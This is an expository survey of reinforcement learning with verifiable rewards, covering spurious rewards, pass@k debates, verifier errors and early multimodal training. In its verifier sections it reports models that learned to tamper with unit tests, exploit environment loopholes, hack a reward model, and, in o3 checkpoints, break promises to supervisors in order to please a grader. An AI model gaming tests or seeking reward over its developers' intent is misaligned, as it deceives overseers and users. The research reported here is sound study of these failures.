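GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a random reward raises a rollout's probability as often as it lowers it. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 attributes the model's drift under random rewards to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.9 when the policy generated the batch has a lower limit of 0.72. If its probability drops below that, clipping removes the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never removes upward pushes on this token. On average, clipping therefore makes already likely tokens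 more likely. Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains, though some individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

Others dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues for memorisation. The other explanation is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, because the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. The review considers the question open.

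*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also replaced the questions with random tokens. The result depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and this pattern held for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. Qwen's memory of test problems is therefore less likely to be the only explanation, at least for this kind of gain.

Another possible explanation is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template, 61.6% with four worked examples and 69.0% with no template. Training with random rewards for 300 steps brought it to 70.8%. The test settings weren't identical, but removing the template seems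 to have raised the score about as much as that training did.

These results are a good reason to distrust gains reported only on Qwen2.5 models and old benchmarks. They are weaker evidence against RLVR with correct rewards, which also helped the Llama and OLMo models and had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME.

### What a falling average can hide

The first reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@256 is an average over problems, so it can fall even while the model gains some problems, if it loses more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes and tracked individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved early in training, but a larger number went from being solved at least once to being failed in all 256 attempts. Since 256 failures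 don't prove that a problem is impossible for the model, some of the changes in both directions must be chance.

One explanation is that most of the training can't raise pass@256. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, so at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Reinforcing that solution further improves pass@1 but can only reduce coverage on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that drop with almost no loss in pass@1.

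Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This would be impossible under GRPO, because every rollout in such a group has zero advantage. Here, however, the verifier returns −1 for a wrong answer and the group's mean isn't subtracted, so training makes each failure less likely. That moves probability to other answers, presumably including some correct ones. What a model can learn from a problem it always fails therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

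### Longer training

ProRL (2025) tested whether Yue and colleagues had looked at training runs that were too short. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's longer training kept expanding the set of problems the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but progress levelled off on other tasks.

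This seems to contradict the finding that extra passes reduce pass@256, but Yuan and colleagues repeated one fixed set of mathematics problems that the model had largely mastered. More steps can give the model more practice on problems it already solves or more chances to find a first solution to those it doesn't, so the number of steps alone doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

### Combining simple skills

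In a different reply, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR only strengthens existing skills, but argue that this is enough to create new abilities. They start with how the chance of solving a long problem depends on the chance of getting each step right. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. It can then solve the problem in a handful of tries, although it has learned no new steps.

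To test this, they invented four algebraic systems that are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding the positions of their corresponding letters in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with a single operation, and tested them on 800 problems that chain two to five operations.

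After training, a model reliably solved 22.6% of the test problems it had failed in all 128 attempts before training, where the researchers defined "reliably" as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on those problems was about 60%. The success rate on a chain also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

The 0.3⁵ example shows how close the two positions are. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% has only a 27% chance of being solved within 128 attempts, so Wang and colleagues would usually class it as beyond the base model. The chance rises to 92% within the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on the AIME, so they would usually class it as within the base model's reach. With longer chains, the disagreement is no longer only about definitions. Over ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from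 about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 35, and no one samples a model 170,000 times per problem.

The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models declined much less. The experiment used artificial problems whose steps are all of one kind. In real mathematics, the difficult part is often choosing the steps, and practice on single operations may not improve that.

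### Supplying a first success

Another option for problems with no successful rollout is to bring in a solution from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, do this in three rounds. In each, they sample up to 256 attempts at every training problem and pick ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that are just out of its reach at 256. A teacher model writes worked solutions to these 20 problems. The researchers fine-tune the model on the solutions and then apply ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

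Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, but with GRPO alone it fell by half a point. The new models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. But 350 cases were unsolved after training, so the new models must have failed 38 that the base models had solved.

The teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand ability, so this result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning does so by itself. It does show that a very small amount of distillation can be enough. The baseline scores also look too low. One of the five models, a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, has a reported pass@1 of 0% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's first distilled model of about that size scored 55.5%. A tight length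 limit or a strict answer format could explain the difference. If so, the model may have solved some of the new problems only because it learned to finish or format its answers properly.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs no teacher. It gives the model the correct answer and asks it to reason towards it, much as STaR did in 2022. Reasoning that ends correctly goes into the prompt of a second copy of the model. The first copy, which sees only the question, then learns to match the second copy's token probabilities. After ten hours of training, Qwen3-8B reached 82.9% on a set of chemistry questions, against 73.9% with GRPO and 41.5% at the start. Higher average accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model can now solve problems the original would have missed even with many samples. But the results do show that a model can still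 learn when every answer in a group is wrong, as long as the correct answer is known.

### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible. RLVR can make a model reliable on problems it previously solved only some of the time, lose some rare solutions, and enable it to complete long chains of steps it could already do individually. Verma's test of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fits this picture: pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. A small net loss on one test can't support Verma's general conclusion that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities.

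The real conflict is over whether a trained model always stays within its base model's limits. The results of Wang and colleagues are evidence against this for any realistic number of attempts. So is one result from Cai and colleagues, in which GRPO without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, though this comparison shares the doubtful baselines. The survey on human supervision suggests that such disagreements often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. Qwen2.5 models had seen a lot of mathematics before Yue and colleagues tested them, which left little for training to add, whereas the invented algebra was new to every model.

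Studies of the networks' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and presents this as evidence of new behaviour. The two papers examine different parts of the network's activity, so both observations may be correct even though their conclusions conflict.

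Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and short runs. The GRPO run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. The systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026 would be the natural test, but outsiders know too little about their training to make the comparison.

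## Imperfect verifiers and tasks without one

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a right answer that earns no reward, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2 and the program only compares text. A false positive is a wrong output that earns the reward, like the faulty function in the earlier Fibonacci example, which showed that a verifiable reward can be gamed. A model can also earn full reward for a correct answer about a picture without using the picture.

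### How often verifiers are wrong

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured both errors for several cheap verifiers. They compared each verifier's verdicts on solutions by two small Qwen3 models with the true results, which they kept out of training. These are the figures for the 4-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning:

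| Problems | Verifier | Wrong solutions that passed | Share of passing solutions that were wrong | Share of rejected solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public unit tests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public unit tests | 10.8% | 24.0% | 0% |
| TACO (programming) | Public unit tests | 12.1% | 64.5% | 0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Checks of format and allowed values | 65.2% | 73.0% | 0% |
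| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors itself | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.2% |

The third and fourth columns differ because most of the programs were wrong. On CodeContests, about 250 of every 1,000 programs were correct, and all of them passed. About 65 of the 750 wrong programs also passed, so roughly a fifth of the 315 rewarded programs were wrong. The tests for TACO were only slightly weaker, but the figures imply that only about 6% of the model's programs were correct, so nearly two thirds of the rewards went to wrong programs. A test that works well on easy problems can therefore be a poor reward on hard ones, where fewer of the programs are correct.

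The zeros in the last column follow from the definition, since a correct program passes any valid test. The model checking its own mathematics could make false rejections, but by these figures it rejected only about 0.5% of all correct solutions. A program that compares written answers can also reject correct ones, and its rate of false negatives depends on how many equivalent forms it recognises.

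### What each error does to training

Let *a* be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong output and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. A right output then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the average advantage of being right is

(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If a verifier's errors are random, training still moves in the right direction, though more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The difference between these rates is 0.91 for the public tests on CodeContests but only 0.12 for the model judging its own mathematics.

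In practice, the verifier's errors follow patterns that the policy can learn. Suppose four of eight solutions reach the right answer, but two of them write it in a form the verifier doesn't recognise. GRPO gives the two recognised solutions an advantage of +1.73 and the other two −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. The policy will probably learn to write the accepted form, and the false negatives will disappear. False negatives do more damage when every right solution in the group uses the unrecognised form, because the model then learns nothing from the problem. They also do more damage when the stored answer is wrong.

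False positives tend to become more common during training. If only one of 16 programs passes the tests for a hard problem, and it does so by exploiting a gap in the tests, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. The policy then produces more programs like it. The rates in the table were measured before training, so they are probably too low for a model partway through training. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that measure a verifier's error rate once and correct for it.

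Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models by RLVR on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to change the tests instead of solving the tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that models trained in four environments with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Even with a formal proof checker, a program can pass because its specification is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs that they meet a specification. The paper's filters caught obvious violations but could not reliably detect incomplete specifications. Partial credit for programs that merely compiled helped training get started, but it also encouraged the model to write templates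 just to compile.

### DeepSeek's helpfulness reward

The reward hacking that DeepSeek documented involved a learned reward. Guo and colleagues trained a policy on scores from their helpfulness reward model and tested it on Codeforces problems during training. Over several hundred steps, the score kept rising while the policy solved fewer of the problems. They attribute this to biases in the reward model, which let the policy earn high scores for answers that people wouldn't prefer.

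The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The reward model was trained only on questions that don't require reasoning, so there was no reason to expect its score to track programming ability. The policy may have lost some of that ability while becoming more helpful on ordinary requests. Human ratings of its answers would have shown whether it was also exploiting errors in the reward model. Either way, a developer who monitored only the reward would have missed the decline in programming ability.

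Because of this risk, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. R1's Codeforces rating still rose over the final stage, so the limit seems to have prevented a serious loss, but it didn't improve the reward model. Guo and colleagues write that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem.

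### Learning only from proven failures

The zeros in the table suggest another way to use a weak check. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), makes rejected solutions less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones.

For a rejected solution *y* to problem *x*, let *u* = π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*), the policy's probability for the solution divided by that of a frozen reference model. The loss, which training minimises, is

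*L* = (2/β) log(1 + *u*^β)

Here β controls how sharply the loss levels off and is not the KL coefficient of earlier sections. The force pushing down the solution's log-probability is 2*u*^β / (1 + *u*^β). With β = 1, that force is 1 when the policy and the reference agree, and falls to 0.18 once the solution is ten times less likely under the policy than under the reference. Training therefore pushes much less on failed solutions that it has already made unlikely.

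The policy can learn from a failure what to avoid, but not what to do instead. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 programs pass, it penalises the other 12 at a quarter of full strength, on the assumption that some of the freed probability will go to solutions like those that passed. If none pass, it skips the problem. Yuan and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, did the opposite, and training only on groups with no correct answer improved pass@256. In tests by Xu and colleagues, however, the weighted version did better than unweighted ones. The two experiments used different losses and tasks, so neither experiment establishes how best to use a group of failures.

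For CodeContests, the 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Training on public tests | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Failures weighted more than successes | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO also had the best pass@16 in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 29.5% on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model and 23.3% for GRPO.

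With a single attempt, though, GRPO did far better. It gained 12 points even though about a fifth of its rewards initially went to wrong programs. NOPO gained 2 points, and its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench fell slightly. Even unreliable successes carry a lot of information about what a correct program looks like. GRPO is better for a user who wants one answer, and NOPO for a system that writes hundreds of programs and has some better way to choose among them.

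It's also unclear how much of NOPO's lead comes from avoiding false positives. As the previous section showed, GRPO often reduces pass@*k* at large *k* even with an exact verifier, and a method that reinforces nothing would avoid much of that loss too.

Reliable rejections are harder to get for proofs in ordinary language. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has a language model look for errors at several levels of detail and rejects a solution only when an independent check confirms an error. The method tries to catch as many errors as possible within a set limit on how many valid solutions it may reject. According to the paper, earlier language-model checkers had found real errors in published papers but also raised many false alarms.

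### Rubrics and judges

An essay or a research plan has no stored answer and few errors that a program could prove. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Suppose a summary of a medical trial should give the number of patients (weight 2), report the main result with its uncertainty (weight 3) and mention that the doctors knew who received the drug (weight 1). A summary that meets only the first two criteria scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Developers can also use a generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, unlike a reward model that returns only a number.

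A rubric splits the judge's task into smaller questions, which can make its verdicts easier to inspect. But a summary can meet every criterion and still be badly written or misleading. Splitting the task can also cause new mistakes. According to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a judge that assesses parts in isolation can wrongly fail them when it lacks the context.

A judge's errors on essays are hard to measure because there are no true verdicts to compare with, but math problems with known answers can serve as a substitute. In the OlympiadBench experiment, Xu and colleagues ignored the answer key and trained the models on their own judgments. The 4-billion-parameter model had failed to catch seven in eight of its wrong solutions. GRPO raised its pass@16 only from 73.8% to 74.4%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 74.4% to 77.0%. With public tests on CodeContests,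 the gains had been 2.6 and 6.5 points. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but small gains are to be expected when correct solutions earn an average reward only 0.12 higher than wrong ones.

A stronger, separate judge would probably catch more errors than a model reviewing its own work. But the judge's weaknesses are spread over billions of parameters, which makes them harder to repair than a known gap in a rule, and a developer may learn of them only after the policy has learned to exploit them. The judge must also reason about every rollout, which usually takes much more compute than comparing two numbers.

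### Siding with the grader

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its users intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look identical when the grader rewards what users intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on that belief.

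Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. For the other, they said the reverse. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. Both copies then wrote code. If each tended to use the quotation marks that its documents said the grader prefers, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

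They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the preference for the grader's style over that of users, leadership or European law grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences among the other three changed little, so the later checkpoints weren't simply better at learning whatever the documents said. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

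A second experiment put honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

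In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. The documents hadn't made the late checkpoint dishonest, because its rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of them. It kept its promise mainly when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said its developers didn't want honesty.

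Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood Research's two models that had learned to tamper with unit tests. On short Python tasks, the altered gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The altered Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tests, so training on a reward with a loophole seems to have taught the models more than how to tamper with tests.

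The o3 result comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and none of these checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026), a first attempt to repeat the result on another model, reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had needed many revisions of their documents to get reliable measurements, so the null result may be due to the method rather than a difference in Olmo. But it is a reason not to assume that every RLVR run has this effect.

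Variety in training may be one reason models learn to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a run spreads 1,000 updates over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them can be reinforced about 10 times, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced 1,000 times.

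*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar result in a toy model but presents it as a hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. The o3 study can't confirm this because it followed one run and didn't vary the training tasks.

Training on varied environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the user intends, since both can work in many environments. The verifier's mistakes favour reward-seeking, because when a wrong output can pass, a model that aims at the grader can earn a reward that a model trying to do the task properly would miss.

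## Why the method was slow to reach multimodal models

Nearly all the models described so far learned from text problems. In *Visual-RFT* (March 2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues still called R1-style training "under-explored" in multimodal models, which take images, video or sound as well as text.

That description soon went out of date. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the spring of 2025, listed 43 multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning, 34 of them for images. By August, *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) organised more than 200 works. The second count also includes image generators and models that control robots, so comparing it with the first would exaggerate the growth.

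By late 2026, RLVR was a usual part of training. *StructReward* (2026) calls it "a central post-training mechanism", and *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it "now common" for multimodal models. Both descriptions come from researchers who work on the method, but Cho and colleagues also tested 22 public variants of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and reinforcement learning had produced most of them.

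### o1 and Kimi k1.5

Two models don't fit the claim that the field was unexplored. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the first, o1, scored 78.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and 73.9% on MathVista, a set of math problems about diagrams, charts and photographs. OpenAI called it the first model to compete with human experts on MMMU.

These scores were 9 and 10 points above GPT-4o's, a much smaller lead than the 65 points on the AIME. OpenAI has never said whether o1's reinforcement learning included images. o1 may have learned to reason from text problems and then applied that skill to images, so its scores don't show that anyone had used RLVR on images.

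Kimi k1.5 is a clearer exception, a single model that Moonshot AI trained by reinforcement learning on text and image problems together (Kimi Team, 2025). Its report came out in the same month as R1, so Moonshot must have started before DeepSeek's recipe was public.

After pretraining and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on a small set of long, checked chains of thought for both text and image questions, much like R1's cold start. The image problems for reinforcement learning came from three sources:

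- **Real material**, such as science questions with figures, charts to analyse, and photographs whose location the model had to guess.
- **Synthetic scenes**, which a program generated to train spatial and geometric reasoning.
- **Rendered text**, meaning documents and code turned into pictures, so that the model would answer equally well from a screenshot and from plain text.

Moonshot estimated each problem's difficulty by having the fine-tuned model answer it ten times. It left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, and dropped problems whose answers the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning. This filtering removes questions that are easy to guess, but not those a model can solve by reasoning from the text without the picture.

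The algorithm, a variant of policy mirror descent, is close to GRPO. It samples *k* answers to a problem and averages this update over them:

(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*) ∇log π(*y*ⱼ | *x*) − (τ/2) ∇[log(π(*y*ⱼ | *x*) / πᵢ(*y*ⱼ | *x*))]²

Here *r̄* is the group's mean reward, πᵢ is the policy at the start of the current round, and τ sets how strongly the second term keeps the new policy close to πᵢ. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

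Moonshot also added a reward for short answers. Within each group it computed

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Moonshot added a length reward, λ, to the reward for each correct answer. A wrong answer received λ only if λ was negative. If a group's answers range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, λ is 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 2,000, and -0.5 at 3,000. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short, so the model can't earn the bonus by stopping before it has solved the problem. Moonshot introduced the length reward only after an initial period of training, because it could slow early learning.

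Kimi's reward for mathematics came from a learned model that compared each answer with the reference. The model generated written reasoning before its verdict and was right in about 98.5% of manual spot checks, compared with 84.4% for a version that only returned a score. This part of the reward was therefore not strictly verifiable, although it depended on a known answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, OpenAI's figures | o1, Moonshot's figures | Kimi k1.5 |
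|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 69.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| MathVista | 63.8% | 73.9% | 71.0% | 74.9% |

Kimi k1.5 also scored 38.6% on MathVision, a harder set of competition problems with pictures. The two sets of figures for o1 may refer to different versions of the model. By either set, Kimi was slightly ahead of o1 on MathVista and well behind it on MMMU, where Kimi barely beat GPT-4o. Moonshot published no comparison with a version trained on text problems alone, so it isn't clear how much the image problems contributed.

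Moonshot released neither the model's parameters nor its training data, and OpenAI released even less about o1. In early 2025, the field mainly lacked published work that other researchers could reproduce.

### A recipe only weeks old

Researchers have given several reasons for the gap. Dozens of models appeared within about four months of R1, so a good explanation should involve something that changed at the start of 2025.

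The timing suggests that the lack of an open recipe was one reason for the delay. DeepSeek published its recipe in January 2025 for a text-only model, and *Visual-RFT* appeared in March. The survey by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation, since 28 of the 34 image models it lists used GRPO or a variant of it. The starting models were not all new. Nine of the 34 projects used Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, which anyone could have downloaded in 2024.

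The main parts of the recipe, training against an answer key and GRPO, were already about a year old when R1 appeared, so the recipe's newness can't fully explain the delay. Earlier experiments had brought much smaller gains. R1 gave researchers a reason to expect much larger ones, which probably mattered as much as the instructions.

### Reinforcement learning for other purposes

According to *Visual-RFT*, developers had used reinforcement learning on vision-language models mainly to match human preferences and to reduce hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that aren't in the picture. If one of two captions for a beach photo mentions a dog that isn't there, a rater prefers the other, and training on many such choices makes invented details rarer. This training makes descriptions more accurate but gives a model little practice at problems that take many steps.

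*Visual-RFT* cites eight earlier papers as evidence for the statement, but it is a weak explanation. It describes what researchers were doing instead of using verifiable rewards, but not what stopped them. If anything, the earlier work should have made the change easier, because programs for reinforcement learning on vision-language models already existed.

### Too few hard problems with checkable answers

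*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the delay to a shortage of suitable problems. A mathematics problem can combine many facts into one number that a program can check, but the contents of an image can rarely be reduced to such an answer. Short questions about an image usually test only a small part of it, while a full description can run to 200 words and is nearly impossible to grade by rule.

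Researchers made visual problems that a program could check by planting mistakes in image captions. They took long captions written by people and had GPT-4 change a few words in each, turning a blue umbrella into a red one, for example. The model is given the picture and the altered caption and has to find the wrong words, and a program checks its answer by matching text. The researchers made 875,000 such problems from 384,000 captioned images. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on MathVision from 35.2% to 40.1%, although the problems weren't about mathematics.

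Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint ten months later in *SSL-R1*, calling the human-labelled data that multimodal RLVR requires very expensive. They obtain rewards from the images themselves. For example, a program could rotate a photograph by a set angle, then check the model's estimate of that angle without a human label.

Both papers use the shortage to motivate their own method, but neither measures how many usable problems existed, so the claim is more an informed opinion than a finding. Some checkable problems had been available for years, including those in Geometry3K, a 2021 collection of geometry questions with diagrams. By November 2026, Cho and colleagues had assembled 49,105 training questions, each with several images and a checkable answer.

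A narrower version of the complaint still holds, because checkable problems that a model can solve only by looking carefully at an image are much scarcer than those that merely include one. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced every training image in Geometry3K with a gray rectangle, and a 3-billion-parameter model still made about half of the usual gain.

### New rules for visual answers

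Some visual tasks have answers that exact matching can't grade. If a model must draw a box around a cat, a box that is one pixel too wide is practically right but doesn't equal the stored answer. *Visual-RFT* says people had assumed reinforcement fine-tuning was only for fields like mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but it cites no source for this.

The speed of later work is the clearest evidence against this reason. Computer vision researchers had long scored their models by measuring how much two boxes overlap, and *Visual-RFT* used that measure as a reward within weeks of R1. By spring, Zhou and colleagues had listed reward rules for outlining objects, describing the relations between them and several other tasks. Questions answered with a number or a word had never needed a new rule.

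### Little long reasoning to reinforce

In early 2025, open vision-language models rarely wrote long chains of thought, so reinforcement learning had little long reasoning to strengthen. Zhou and colleagues argue that without a reasonable starting point, rewards become too rare and training can collapse into useless behaviour. They make this argument in general terms, citing R1's cold start, but don't measure how vision-language models reasoned before training.

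Their own table is evidence against it. Of the 34 image models, 19 began reinforcement learning without an extra round of fine-tuning, though most had already had general instruction training. For two of the 19, VisualThinker-R1-Zero and MM-Eureka, researchers reported changing answer lengths and "aha moments" like R1-Zero's. "Aha" phrases are weak evidence of better reasoning, as DeepSeek's base model showed, but these models evidently didn't need long examples to begin producing them.

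GRPO needs some correct attempts, but they don't have to be long. Ye and colleagues used a small model that answered 17.5% of the Geometry3K test questions correctly before training. If it had that success rate on every training problem, about 62% of groups of five rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers. The true share would be lower because some problems are much harder than others. Over 100 training steps with the real images, the model's accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points.

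The lack of long reasoning affected how developers trained their models. Vision-R1 first built a set of worked reasoning about images, and Skywork R1V connected an image encoder to a text model that could already reason. These steps can improve the method's results, but the other projects did not need them to start.

### Reasoning from a misread image

If a model misreads the length of a triangle's side as 3 instead of 8, it can check every line of its algebra, find no mistake and still give the wrong answer. It could look at the picture again, since the image tokens remain in its input, but the reward doesn't specifically encourage this. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) argues that a reward for the final answer gives little information about whether the reasoning used the image. According to Zhou and colleagues, R1-Onevision's developers warned that long reasoning can even lead a model to overlook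 visual information.

This reason began as an argument but now has experimental support. When Ye and colleagues trained their small model for 400 steps with real images, its accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on finding a named point in a graph and reading its position fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These results come from two runs of one model. A shorter run with a 7-billion-parameter model slightly improved the same skill, so the loss isn't inevitable.

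The many papers published in 2025 are weaker evidence against poor image perception than against the other proposed reasons, because the number of papers doesn't show whether models got better at reading images. But poor perception was never a strong explanation for the delay. A model that misreads some images can still earn rewards on others, and its benchmark scores can rise without its perception improving.

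## The first multimodal experiments (2025)

The first open experiments with images kept DeepSeek's training loop and changed what the verifier checked. In March 2025, *Visual-RFT* used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2-VL to name and locate objects in photographs. The same month, other groups applied the method to mathematics problems with diagrams, to videos and to sound recordings. Most reported that it beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data, often by a wide margin.

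### Rewards for naming and locating objects

For image classification, the reward is nearly the same as R1-Zero's. For example, a model given a photograph of a plant gets 1 point for naming the species correctly, plus a format reward.

To locate an object, the model describes a box around it with four whole numbers between 0 and 1,000. Since exact matching is too strict for boxes, Liu, Sun and colleagues scored each one by its intersection over union (IoU):

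IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the true box is 100 units on each side, and the model predicts a box of the same size 50 units too far to the right. The boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square units and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is one third. A shift of 25 units gives 0.60, and a shift of 10 gives 0.82.

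Graded scores let GRPO learn from imperfect answers. If three rollouts are off by 10, 25 and 50 units and a fourth misses the object entirely, a reward based on IoU alone gives them advantages of +1.24, +0.53, −0.34 and −1.43. Under exact matching, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the image.

A picture may contain several objects, so the model can draw several boxes and gives each one a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The program matches these boxes to the true ones, starting with the most confident. A box with no match, or with too little overlap, gets an IoU of 0. The reward has three parts:

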